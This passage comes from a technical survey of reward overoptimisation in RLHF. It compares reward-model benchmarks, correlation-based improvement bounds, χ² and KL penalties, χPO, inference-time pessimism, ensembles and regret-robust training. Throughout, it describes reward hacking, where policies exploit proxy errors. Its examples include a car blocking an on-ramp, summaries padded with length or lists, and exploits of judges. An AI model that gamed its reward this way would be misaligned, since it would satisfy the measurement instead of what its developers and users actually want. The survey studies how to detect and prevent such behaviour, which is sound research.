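|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair, good model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair, better model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs, better model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs, several strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

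The two single-pair rows support the theory best. The better model's pair gave higher accuracy on high-quality responses and lower accuracy on low-quality ones, and the resulting policies won more often. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because win rates rose while accuracy on high-quality pairs fell slightly.

Refinement delayed overoptimisation in long runs but did not prevent it. *CARE* (2026) attributes this to setting the criteria before training and leaving them unchanged. As the policy changes, the highest-scoring responses change too, and the criteria become less accurate on them. The paper's method revises the criteria during training.

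### What reward-model benchmarks can predict

Accuracy partly predicts how well a reward model works for optimization. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and used each in turn as the true reward for the others. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how much of the achievable gain best-of-n preserved, and 0.61 for PPO. For PPO, the most informative test pairs were those whose preferred response ranked high, which agrees with the analysis of errors among the highest scores. For best-of-n, pairs whose preferred response came from the middle of the ranking were more informative.

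If the proxy's error were independent normal noise, accuracy alone would determine the true reward's share of the proxy gain. At accuracy a, the share would be sin²(180° × (a − ½)), or 50% at 75% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. Wen and colleagues found that proxies of similar accuracy behaved very differently depending on which reward model served as the true reward. Under best-of-n, the true reward hardly fell when it came from the model trained on unflipped labels, but fell noticeably with nearly all proxies when it came from a model trained with 15% of labels flipped.

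Their reward models differed mainly in label noise. Public reward models also differ in size, training data and design, and accuracy predicts less about them. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 public reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. They proposed *harm-aware accuracy*, which counts a wrongly ordered pair as an error only if the worse response scores at least as high as the policy's average, since errors below that average are usually benign.

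Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on each kind of accuracy.

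| Policy | Loss when choosing by accuracy | Loss when choosing by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 3% |

These accuracies were measured on the prompts used in training. When Shang and colleagues instead measured accuracy on a public benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), it predicted the results much less well. The benchmark's own tests also show that its scores do little to separate good reward models. Eight strong reward models classed there as well matched to the policy scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best of these policies.

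Other benchmarks measure different properties of the reward model. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that explain their verdicts, and scores them on whether the verdict is correct and the explanation is sound. On one dataset, this combined score had a correlation of 0.947 with the quality of the trained policies, while accuracy alone predicted it weakly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model follows individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with the results of best-of-n and PPO than other benchmarks' scores do.

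Even a better benchmark would have difficulty predicting training results if it gave each reward model a single score, because the same reward model can help one policy and harm another. In the experiments by Shang and colleagues, a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model called InternLM2 had an accuracy of 83%, slightly above the median. It produced the largest gain of all 13 reward models for the OLMo policy. For the smaller Llama policy, it lowered the true reward by 1.9 while every other reward model raised it, and the trained policy won less than 1% of comparisons with the original.

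## Can staying close to the starting model guarantee an improvement?

The same reward model can improve one policy and damage another, so a guarantee has to cover the reward model and the base policy together. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan do this in *Correlated Proxies* by defining a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward across the base policy's behaviour. A proxy may be wrong by any amount on behaviour the base policy never produces.

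One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars join a highway. Under ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. But a self-driving car trained to maximise it stops on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it. Highway traffic then flows faster, but the blocked cars never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation under ordinary driving doesn't reveal the problem.

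### A lower bound on the true gain

Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy (the paper calls it r). Let g be the gain in proxy reward, divided by the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. For any policy that gives only responses the base policy could give, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × [g − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. The proof has four steps.

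1. Standardise both rewards, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy.
2. Subtract ρ times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy. Under the base policy, the difference has mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ².
3. The average of this difference under the new policy equals the base policy's average of (π/π₀ − 1) times the difference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²).
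4. The same average also equals g minus ρ times the standardised true gain. Rearranging gives the bound.

A poor proxy lowers the maximum value of the bound, despite the division by ρ, because it also increases the amount subtracted. The bound is at most √χ² × (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ, which is 0.05√χ² at ρ = 0.1 and 0.5√χ² at ρ = 0.8.

In the crashing-program example, ρ is 0.81 and the standard deviations are 0.475 for the true reward and 0.487 for the proxy. At λ = 1, the proxy rises by 0.290, or 0.595 standard deviations. Subtracting √(0.347 × 0.384) = 0.365 leaves 0.230. Dividing this by ρ and multiplying by 0.475 gives a guaranteed gain of 0.135 in the true reward.

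| λ | χ² | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | +0.135 | +0.180 |
| 2 | 2.93 | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| 3 | 14.1 | −0.107 | −0.105 |

The guaranteed gain peaks near λ = 1.7. A developer who stopped there would gain 0.220 in true reward, compared with a maximum of 0.222.

### When the bound is no help

To estimate the ρ used in the calculation, the developer needs true rewards for a sample of base-policy responses. A sample of 100 would miss the exploit C about 37% of the time. In those cases, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, because the two rewards agree on A and B, and the developer would subtract nothing. At λ = 3, the developer would then calculate a guaranteed gain of about 1, even though the true reward falls.

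If a reward model's mean squared error is at most a tenth of the variance of the true reward, its correlation ρ with the true reward is at least 0.9. But even a high correlation guarantees improvement only for policies close to the base policy. If proxy scores are normally distributed under the base policy, the bound is positive for a tilted policy 1 nat away only when ρ is above 0.83. The threshold rises to 0.96 at 2 nats and 0.9998 at 5 nats. The bound can be very conservative, since all these policies would improve the true reward if the error were independent normal noise.

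The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any policy has a positive bound. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases for every ρ between 0 and 1 in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. In their example for ρ = 0.5, the model chooses on two thirds of prompts between a good answer (true reward 1, proxy 1) and a bad one (true reward −1, proxy 0), and the base policy gives each half the time. On the other third, every answer has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. Always giving the good answer raises the average true reward by 0.67, but the bound guarantees only that it won't fall by more than 0.49.

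Pooling the prompts causes the problem, because proxy scores differ between the two kinds of prompt and the policy cannot change which prompts it receives. On the first kind alone, the correlation is 1 and the bound equals the actual gain. For a single prompt with any positive correlation, the bound is always positive for a small enough change to the policy, provided the policy changes each response's probability in proportion to how far its proxy score is from average.

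### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the unknown true reward as an opponent. For each policy, they find the worst true reward with a given mean, variance and correlation with the proxy, and then train the policy to do as well as possible against it. This gives a sharper bound:

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

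The term χ² − g² measures the part of the policy change that does not follow the proxy score. The correlation determines how the rest of the change affects the true reward, so only this part can make the true reward lower than the correlation predicts.

In the crashing-program example, the sharper bound equals the actual gain at every λ. With three responses, only two reward functions fit the same mean, variance and correlation. One is the true reward, with A, B and C worth 1, 0 and −1. The other makes them worth about 0.65, 0.08 and 4.23, so C would be by far the best response. A developer can't tell from the correlation which case holds, and a cautious one has to plan for the first.

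Both bounds are positive exactly when g > √((1 − ρ²)χ²). The sharper bound therefore guarantees a larger gain, but it does not guarantee improvement for any additional policies.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same five environments as Laidlaw and colleagues, including RLHF. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's, as expected since they were trained for this, and were competitive on the true reward. They chose ρ by trying several values and acknowledge that there is no principled way to pick the best one. In a variant, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. A developer can then see from the worst-case weights which features the policy could be exploiting. This variant did worse when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

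### Why χ² restrains rare exploits more than KL

Suppose training maximises the average proxy reward minus (β/2)χ². For small moves, χ²/2 is close to the KL divergence, so this penalty is about as strong as a KL penalty with the same β. Once a response has become much more likely, so that the ratio z = π/π₀ is large, the marginal penalty for raising z further grows like log z under KL and like z under χ².

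The best policy under the χ² penalty multiplies each base probability by

max(0, r̂ − s)/β,

with the threshold s chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the crashing-program example, this linear multiplier gives very different results from KL's exponential one.

| β | Share of C under KL | True reward under KL | Share of C under χ² | True reward under χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.47 | 3% | 0.48 |
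| 0.5 | 16% | 0.48 | 4% | 0.66 |
| 0.33 | 38% | 0.19 | 6% | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 64% | −0.29 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 100% | −1.00 | 23% | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 100% | −1.00 | 52% | −0.03 |

The χ² policy's true reward peaks at 0.875, compared with 0.51 for the KL policy. At its peak, the χ² policy is 1.18 nats from the base, and a tilted policy at that distance has a true reward of 0.34.

As long as every response scores above the threshold, the true gain under the χ² penalty is exactly Cov₀(r*, r̂)/β, or 0.187/β in this example. For tilted policies, this covariance gives only the initial slope of the gain. In this case χ² also equals g², so the sharper bound subtracts nothing. Below β = 0.32, the threshold removes the ordinary response B and the formula no longer applies. Reward hacking begins at about β = 0.03, compared with 0.37 under KL. The χ² penalty therefore leaves much more room for error in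 choosing β, but it still fails if β is too small.

### Agents that take many steps

A model that uses tools takes many actions, and each changes the situation it faces next, so a small change in its choices can have a large effect. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance per step of deleting its only backup. The chance that it does so within 100 steps is about 10%. If training raises the chance per step to 1%, the chance over 100 steps rises to 63%, although the KL divergence at each step is only 0.014 nats.

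Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure distance between occupancy measures, for which their bound holds. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps usually counting for less. They also prove that penalising the average difference in action choices cannot provide such a guarantee, whichever standard divergence a developer uses and however steeply the penalty rises. The averaging matters because, for KL divergence, adding up the steps instead gives the distance between complete sequences of events, which is up to 1.4 nats for the agent with the backup.

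The two ways of measuring distance are identical when the model gives a single response to a prompt. For KL divergence, they are also identical when each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. This no longer holds when tools or other people add unpredictable text.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy of a complex policy exactly, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output to estimate the probability ratio. The table shows the median true reward over five runs in three of their simulators, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

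| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on action choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² on action choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

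In the glucose simulator, measuring closeness by occupancy instead of action choices made a much larger difference than switching from KL to χ². The proxy rewards saving money on insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in action choices, but it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Liu and colleagues found that the second network in this method had too little training, so it underestimated how unusual some behaviour was. As a result, the policy still reached situations that the base policy never visits. Training the network for longer reduced this problem and improved the worst-case results.

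### How much χ² helped in RLHF

For the RLHF test, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained policies with the base policy.

| Training | Median true reward | Median win rate | Win rates over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | | |
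| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 | | |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty it was. The medians for KL and χ² differ by 0.13, less than the variation between the KL runs. The clearer advantage of χ² is reliability, since reward hacking occurred in one of the five KL runs and none of the χ² runs, though so few runs provide only weak evidence. The researchers also chose each penalty's weight using the true reward, which a developer could not do in practice.

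### A guarantee without the correlation

A χ² penalty also gives a regret bound that depends on the reward model's root mean square error ε instead of ρ. Let C* be the coverage of a comparison policy and Ĉ the coverage of the trained policy.

1. By the change-of-distribution inequality, the reward model underrates the comparison policy by at most √(C*ε²) and overrates the trained policy by at most √(Ĉε²).
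2. The trained policy maximises the proxy reward minus (β/2)χ². The comparison policy's proxy reward can therefore exceed its own by at most (β/2)(C* − Ĉ).
3. Adding these gives a regret of at most √(C*ε²) + βC*/2 + [√(Ĉε²) − βĈ/2].
4. The bracket is never more than ε²/(2β), however large Ĉ is.

With β = ε/√C*, the total is 2√(C*ε²), which is within a factor of eight of the limit for any method. The penalty works because it grows faster than the possible error. A KL penalty can't replace it in the fourth step, because Ĉ can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

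Huang and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned this idea into a training method called χPO. It is a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), the method by Rafailov and colleagues that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair, let z_w and z_l be the ratios π/π₀ of the preferred and rejected responses. Both methods minimise

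−log σ(βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l)),

where σ is now the logistic function. DPO uses the link function φ(z) = log z, and χPO uses φ(z) = z + log z. χPO also clips the difference inside the logistic function to a fixed range.

The extra z comes from the χ² penalty, and the logarithm comes from the KL penalty. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can set a probability to exactly zero, which breaks the formula linking rewards to probabilities. Any positive weight on the logarithm gives the same guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the combined penalty makes no response more than 11 times as likely as under the starting model, compared with a limit of about 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone.

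Huang and colleagues prove that, with n labelled comparisons, χPO's regret against any comparison policy is of order √(C*/n) if β is chosen to suit that policy and the network can represent the best penalised policy. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. This factor is about 22,000 at R = 5. It comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, under which labellers almost never choose the worse of two responses whose rewards differ greatly.

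A simplified version of their example shows what the penalty prevents. Half the time, the base policy gives a decent answer worth 0.5. It gives each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time. One rare answer is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all remaining answers. The data contain neither rare answer, and the reward model rates the wrong one as good. Always giving the decent answer would score 0.5. With the best β for each penalty, a KL-penalised policy falls 0.08 short of this and a χ²-penalised one falls 0.01 short. Halving those β values raises the shortfalls to 0.25 and 0.015. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate case in which no KL weight works well.

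They compared the two methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much less sensitive to a poor choice of settings. But the two methods' best results are within the margin of error, and χPO's penalty at a given β is the KL penalty plus a χ² penalty, so part of its advantage comes from being stricter. Its results also worsened after four passes at β = 0.05.

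### The same penalty without training

Huang and colleagues' *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* presents Inference-Time Pessimism, which approximates the χ²-penalised policy by rejection sampling. It draws samples from the base policy and accepts each with some probability.

1. Draw N responses and score them. Find the threshold s at which the average of max(0, r̂ − s)/β over the N responses is 1.
2. Draw up to N new responses, one at a time. Accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, r̂ − s), scaled so that the highest possible score is always accepted.
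3. Return the first accepted response. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base policy.

With the right β, the regret matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the number of draws must be at least of order 1/β, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01 and C* = 10, that is about 320 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms, about twice the best n for best-of-n.

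The guarantee still holds as N grows. When a bad response with base probability 10⁻⁴ wrongly gets the top score, best-of-n almost always returns it once n is large enough. The χ²-penalised policy with β = 0.0032 returns it at most about 3% of the time, however many draws the method uses to approximate that policy. Huang and colleagues note that the method's quality can still decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed bound, but it cannot fall below that bound.

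On the GSM8K problems with the OASST reward model, too many draws lowered best-of-n's accuracy, but the accuracy of Inference-Time Pessimism levelled off. A developer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on C* and ε, which are usually unknown.

Rejection sampling would need far more draws with a KL penalty, because the number of draws must be at least about as large as the largest probability ratio, and under KL that ratio can grow exponentially with 1/β.

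### Moving the reference point

Another approach is to keep the KL penalty but periodically reset its reference to a recent version of the policy. If each stage reached its exact optimum, this would be the same as using a weaker penalty, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(λr̂), and k stages multiply them by exp(kλr̂). In the crashing-program example, three stages at λ = 1 end at the λ = 3 policy, which is worse than the base.

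Any benefit beyond that of a weaker penalty must therefore come from the path that real training takes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the network hardly affect the proxy reward. They found that resets led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, and that this improved results on Reddit summaries.

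The theory assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. If the proxy gives two similar responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy is more likely to produce such pairs, so staying away from sharp peaks avoids some of the reward model's errors. The proof uses continuous actions with normally distributed noise, not text. It also doesn't rule out a flat region in which the reward model is consistently wrong.

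Ackermann and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which favours flat regions directly. In their experiments, the gradient penalty gave higher win rates in RLHF than a KL penalty and stopped policies from exploiting a language-model judge on mathematics problems. It allows the policy to move far from the base model, so bounds that depend on coverage offer little protection.

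### The case for KL

KL divergence is easy to estimate from sampled responses. Each response contributes the logarithm of its probability ratio, which is a sum over its tokens. A χ² penalty uses the ratio itself, which can become enormous for long responses. If the policy raises the log-probability of each of 500 tokens by 0.02, the log ratio is 10 but the ratio is about 22,000. A few such responses can dominate the average. Laidlaw and colleagues had to clip extreme values and discard the top and bottom 1% to keep training stable in their simulators.

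KL penalties also work reasonably well in practice, as the RLHF comparison shows. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty acted much like early stopping. A developer who checks quality during training can often stop before it declines, even without a theorem that guarantees improvement.

Ackermann and colleagues cite two teams, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, that dropped the KL penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards, where it slows training and may not improve the result. A policy has fewer errors to exploit in a rule that checks a final answer than in a learned reward model.

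## Does it help to distrust rewards the model is unsure about?

A KL penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, not on how much evidence there is about the responses it moves towards. A developer can instead lower the reward for responses that the data provide little information about. This is explicit pessimism, whereas a χ² penalty is pessimistic only indirectly.

### One unlucky comparison

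Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that the reward function that best fits the data can be a bad one to optimise. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood.

Their counterexample has four responses and two features that matter. Suppose the features are an invented quotation, worth −1, and a clear layout, worth 0.1. Almost all the comparisons are between a response with both features and one with only the quotation. These comparisons give a precise estimate of the layout's value but no information about the quotation's, because both responses contain the quotation. Only one comparison is between a response with just the quotation and one with neither feature.

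In that comparison, the labeller chooses the invented quotation 27% of the time. Maximum likelihood then gives the quotation about the largest weight the model allows. The table shows this case for 10,000 comparisons. The lower bound is the lowest reward reasonably consistent with the data.

| Response | True reward | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation and layout | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
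| Quotation only | −1 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layout only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Maximising the estimate selects a response that is 1 point worse than the best. More data in the same proportions would leave the average regret near 0.27, because there would still be only one comparison about the quotation. Maximising the lower bound selects the best response, even though that response never appears in the data, because the comparisons measure its one feature well.

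Zhu and colleagues choose the policy with the highest average reward under the worst weights consistent with the comparisons. Apart from a small regularisation term, its regret is at most

(constant/γ) × √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖.

Here d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons and δ the allowed chance that the bound fails. Σ summarises the feature differences in the compared pairs, φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy, and v is a reference vector, such as the most common one in the data. The last factor is large when the comparisons provide little information about how φ* differs from v, so they need to cover only the best policy well. With "neither" as the reference, the factor is about 1 for the layout-only response, but would be about 100 for the response with both features.

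No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. But 1/γ grows exponentially with the largest reward the model allows, and the result depends on the reward being linear. For nonlinear rewards, the paper's error bound contains a term that more data does not remove.

### From uncertainty to a corrected score

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a correction for each response separately. Their reward model gives a distribution p of plausible rewards instead of a single score. An imagined opponent may replace p with a less favourable distribution q, but pays β KL(q ‖ p) for doing so. The corrected score is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

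minimum over q of [average of r under q + β KL(q ‖ p)] = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. The calculation is the one that gave the tilted policy, with the sign reversed, so the opponent tilts p towards low rewards. If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, tilting lowers the mean by σ²/β, and the opponent's payment adds back half of that. The corrected score is therefore

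μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose β = 0.5, and an exploit has a mean score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Its corrected score is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25. A good answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a corrected score of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Tilting on the mean scores multiplies the odds of the exploit against the good answer by 7.4, while tilting on the corrected scores divides those odds by about 10.

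If the policy's KL penalty uses the same β, the correction grows as the penalty weakens. When β is above 1.08, the exploit still has a higher corrected score than the good answer, but the penalty is strong enough that the exploit's odds relative to the good answer rise by at most 26%. Hahami and colleagues use one β for both the correction and the penalty for simplicity, but a developer who wanted more or less caution could set two separate values.

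### When uncertainty should raise the score

The same paper derives an optimistic score, +β log E[exp(r/β)], by averaging the tilting weight exp(r/β) over the plausible rewards. High rewards dominate that average, so uncertainty now raises the score, to μ + σ²/(2β) if the rewards are normally distributed. The exploit would get 4.25 and the good answer 1.09.

Optimism makes sense for exploration, when people will label the responses that the policy tries. Zhu and colleagues note that their analysis also supports this use, where the learner seeks comparisons that past data cover poorly. If an uncertain response turns out to be bad, the new label lowers its score. With a fixed reward model, nothing corrects the mistake, and tilting on the optimistic scores would multiply the odds of the exploit over the good answer by more than 500.

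Averaging the training objective over the plausible rewards gives the mean score, without either correction, because a policy's average reward is linear in the rewards. If p correctly describes the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, training on the mean is the best choice on average. The reason to be pessimistic is therefore that p may be wrong, or that a developer would give up some average reward to avoid the worst outcomes.

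### Ensembles of reward models

An ordinary reward model gives only one score, so researchers often estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their scores differ. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the pessimistic formula, which gives the mean when β is very large, the minimum when β is close to zero, and the variance rule for normal distributions.

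The variance rule can lower the reward too much when the scores are far from normally distributed. Suppose four reward models score a response 3 and a fifth scores it −2. At β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −1.6, but the variance rule gives −6, lower than any of the five scores. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also inaccurate, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

Shifting all the scores for a prompt by a constant is harmless with a single reward model but can also cause problems in an ensemble. If one member scored every response to a prompt three points too low, it would often supply the minimum, and whenever it did, the other members would have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

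Coste and colleagues trained the five reward models in each ensemble on the same data with different random seeds. For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Overoptimisation did not occur with the minimum or the variance rule, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy.

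Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2. With noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when policies were trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% under the variance rule. Policies trained on the mean were apparently exploiting individual members' mistakes.

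### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues obtained less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 responses was best.

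Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately therefore worked better than those whose members shared pretraining. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model. The method of combining the members' scores made little difference.

Reinforcement learning still exploited weaknesses that all the ensemble members shared. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of the model's answers after training on the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case all the members scored the change as an improvement, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

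Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a matching result for averaged scores. As the number k of independently drawn ensemble members grows, the true reward of the tilted policy converges at a rate of 1/√k to the true reward obtained by training on the average reward model, which retains any bias the members share. Convergence may also be slow in practice, because the worst-case constant in their bound grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. For rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about five billion at β = 0.1.

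Ensembles that use less computation may be more exposed to shared errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* attaches several linear output layers to one network and takes the minimum of their scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a measure of uncertainty that can be added to any trained reward model. Both methods save memory and computation, but they do without the separate pretraining that made ensemble members differ most.

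### Planning for the worst regret

Pessimism can also make a policy too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two ways of planning for errors in the reward. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the policy with the highest average reward under the worst plausible reward function. The paper's alternative, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy's average reward falls below that of the best policy for the same reward function.

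They treat a reward function as plausible if its differences from the proxy, added up over all responses to a prompt, come to at most a budget D. For DRO, the worst case takes D away from the response the policy gives most often, so the objective is

(average proxy reward) − D × (highest response probability).

This penalty does not depend on which response is likely, so the policy can reduce it simply by spreading its probability over more responses. In DRRO, the worst case adds D to a response that the policy gives too rarely, so the policy needs to shift probability only toward responses that could plausibly be the best.

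Suppose responses A, B and C have proxy rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Budget D | DRO policy (A, B, C) | DRRO policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 1 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 58%, 33%, 8% |

At D = 1, the DRRO policy has an average proxy reward of 0.875. If A is really worth 2, the policy earns 1.625, and if B is really worth 1.5, it earns 1.125. Its regret is 0.375 in both cases. The DRO policy's regret could reach 0.75, but its reward never falls below 0.25, while the DRRO policy's could fall to 0.125.

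Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the DRRO policy's true reward is at least as high as the DRO policy's. This assumption favours DRRO, since under it, always giving the top-ranked response would do even better. If A were instead an exploit with a true reward of −1 and the other scores were right, the DRO policy's true reward would average −0.25 and the DRRO policy's −0.63.

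Language models have too many possible responses for these policies to be calculated exactly. The training method instead adds a bonus to sampled responses that score highly but have low probability. It also increases the budget as the policy moves away from the base policy. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy without a KL penalty and used a separate, larger reward model as the gold standard. The table shows each method's highest average gain in gold score over five runs, and the gain in proxy score at that point.

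| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 |

DRRO did best, while both ensembles and DRO did worse than ordinary PPO. The ensemble results do not directly contradict those of Coste and colleagues, who compared final scores, because a peak score does not reflect whether a method prevents a later decline. Coste and colleagues also found that PPO needed a small KL penalty even with an ensemble. DRRO's lead comes from a single main setting with small models, and the researchers used a stronger reward model's scores to tune DRRO and set its budget. A simpler version of DRRO, which gave the whole bonus to one sampled response and kept the budget fixed, reached only 1.17.

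### Confident errors

An uncertainty correction helps only if the reward model is less certain about the responses it overrates. Suppose an exploit has a true reward of −1, but every member of an ensemble scores it close to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A good answer scores about 1 with the same standard deviation. At β = 0.5, the corrected scores are 1.91 for the exploit and 0.91 for the good answer. Making the correction stronger lowers both scores equally, so the exploit stays one point ahead.

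Pessimistic maximum likelihood has the same weakness when labellers share a bias, such as a liking for invented quotations.

DRRO does not rely on disagreement, but it applies the same error budget to every response and always gives the largest share of probability to the highest-scoring one. Its training bonus also favours high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives, and early in training a rare exploit is such a response.

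Better calibration can help with some errors. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard comparison data record a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same way, and suggest training on labels that preserve the labeller's confidence. But uncertainty estimates that are accurate on ordinary responses may be inaccurate on the ones a policy reaches after heavy optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared failures of ensemble members to the ensembles' tendency to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suggest methods that explicitly measure how far a response is from the preference data.

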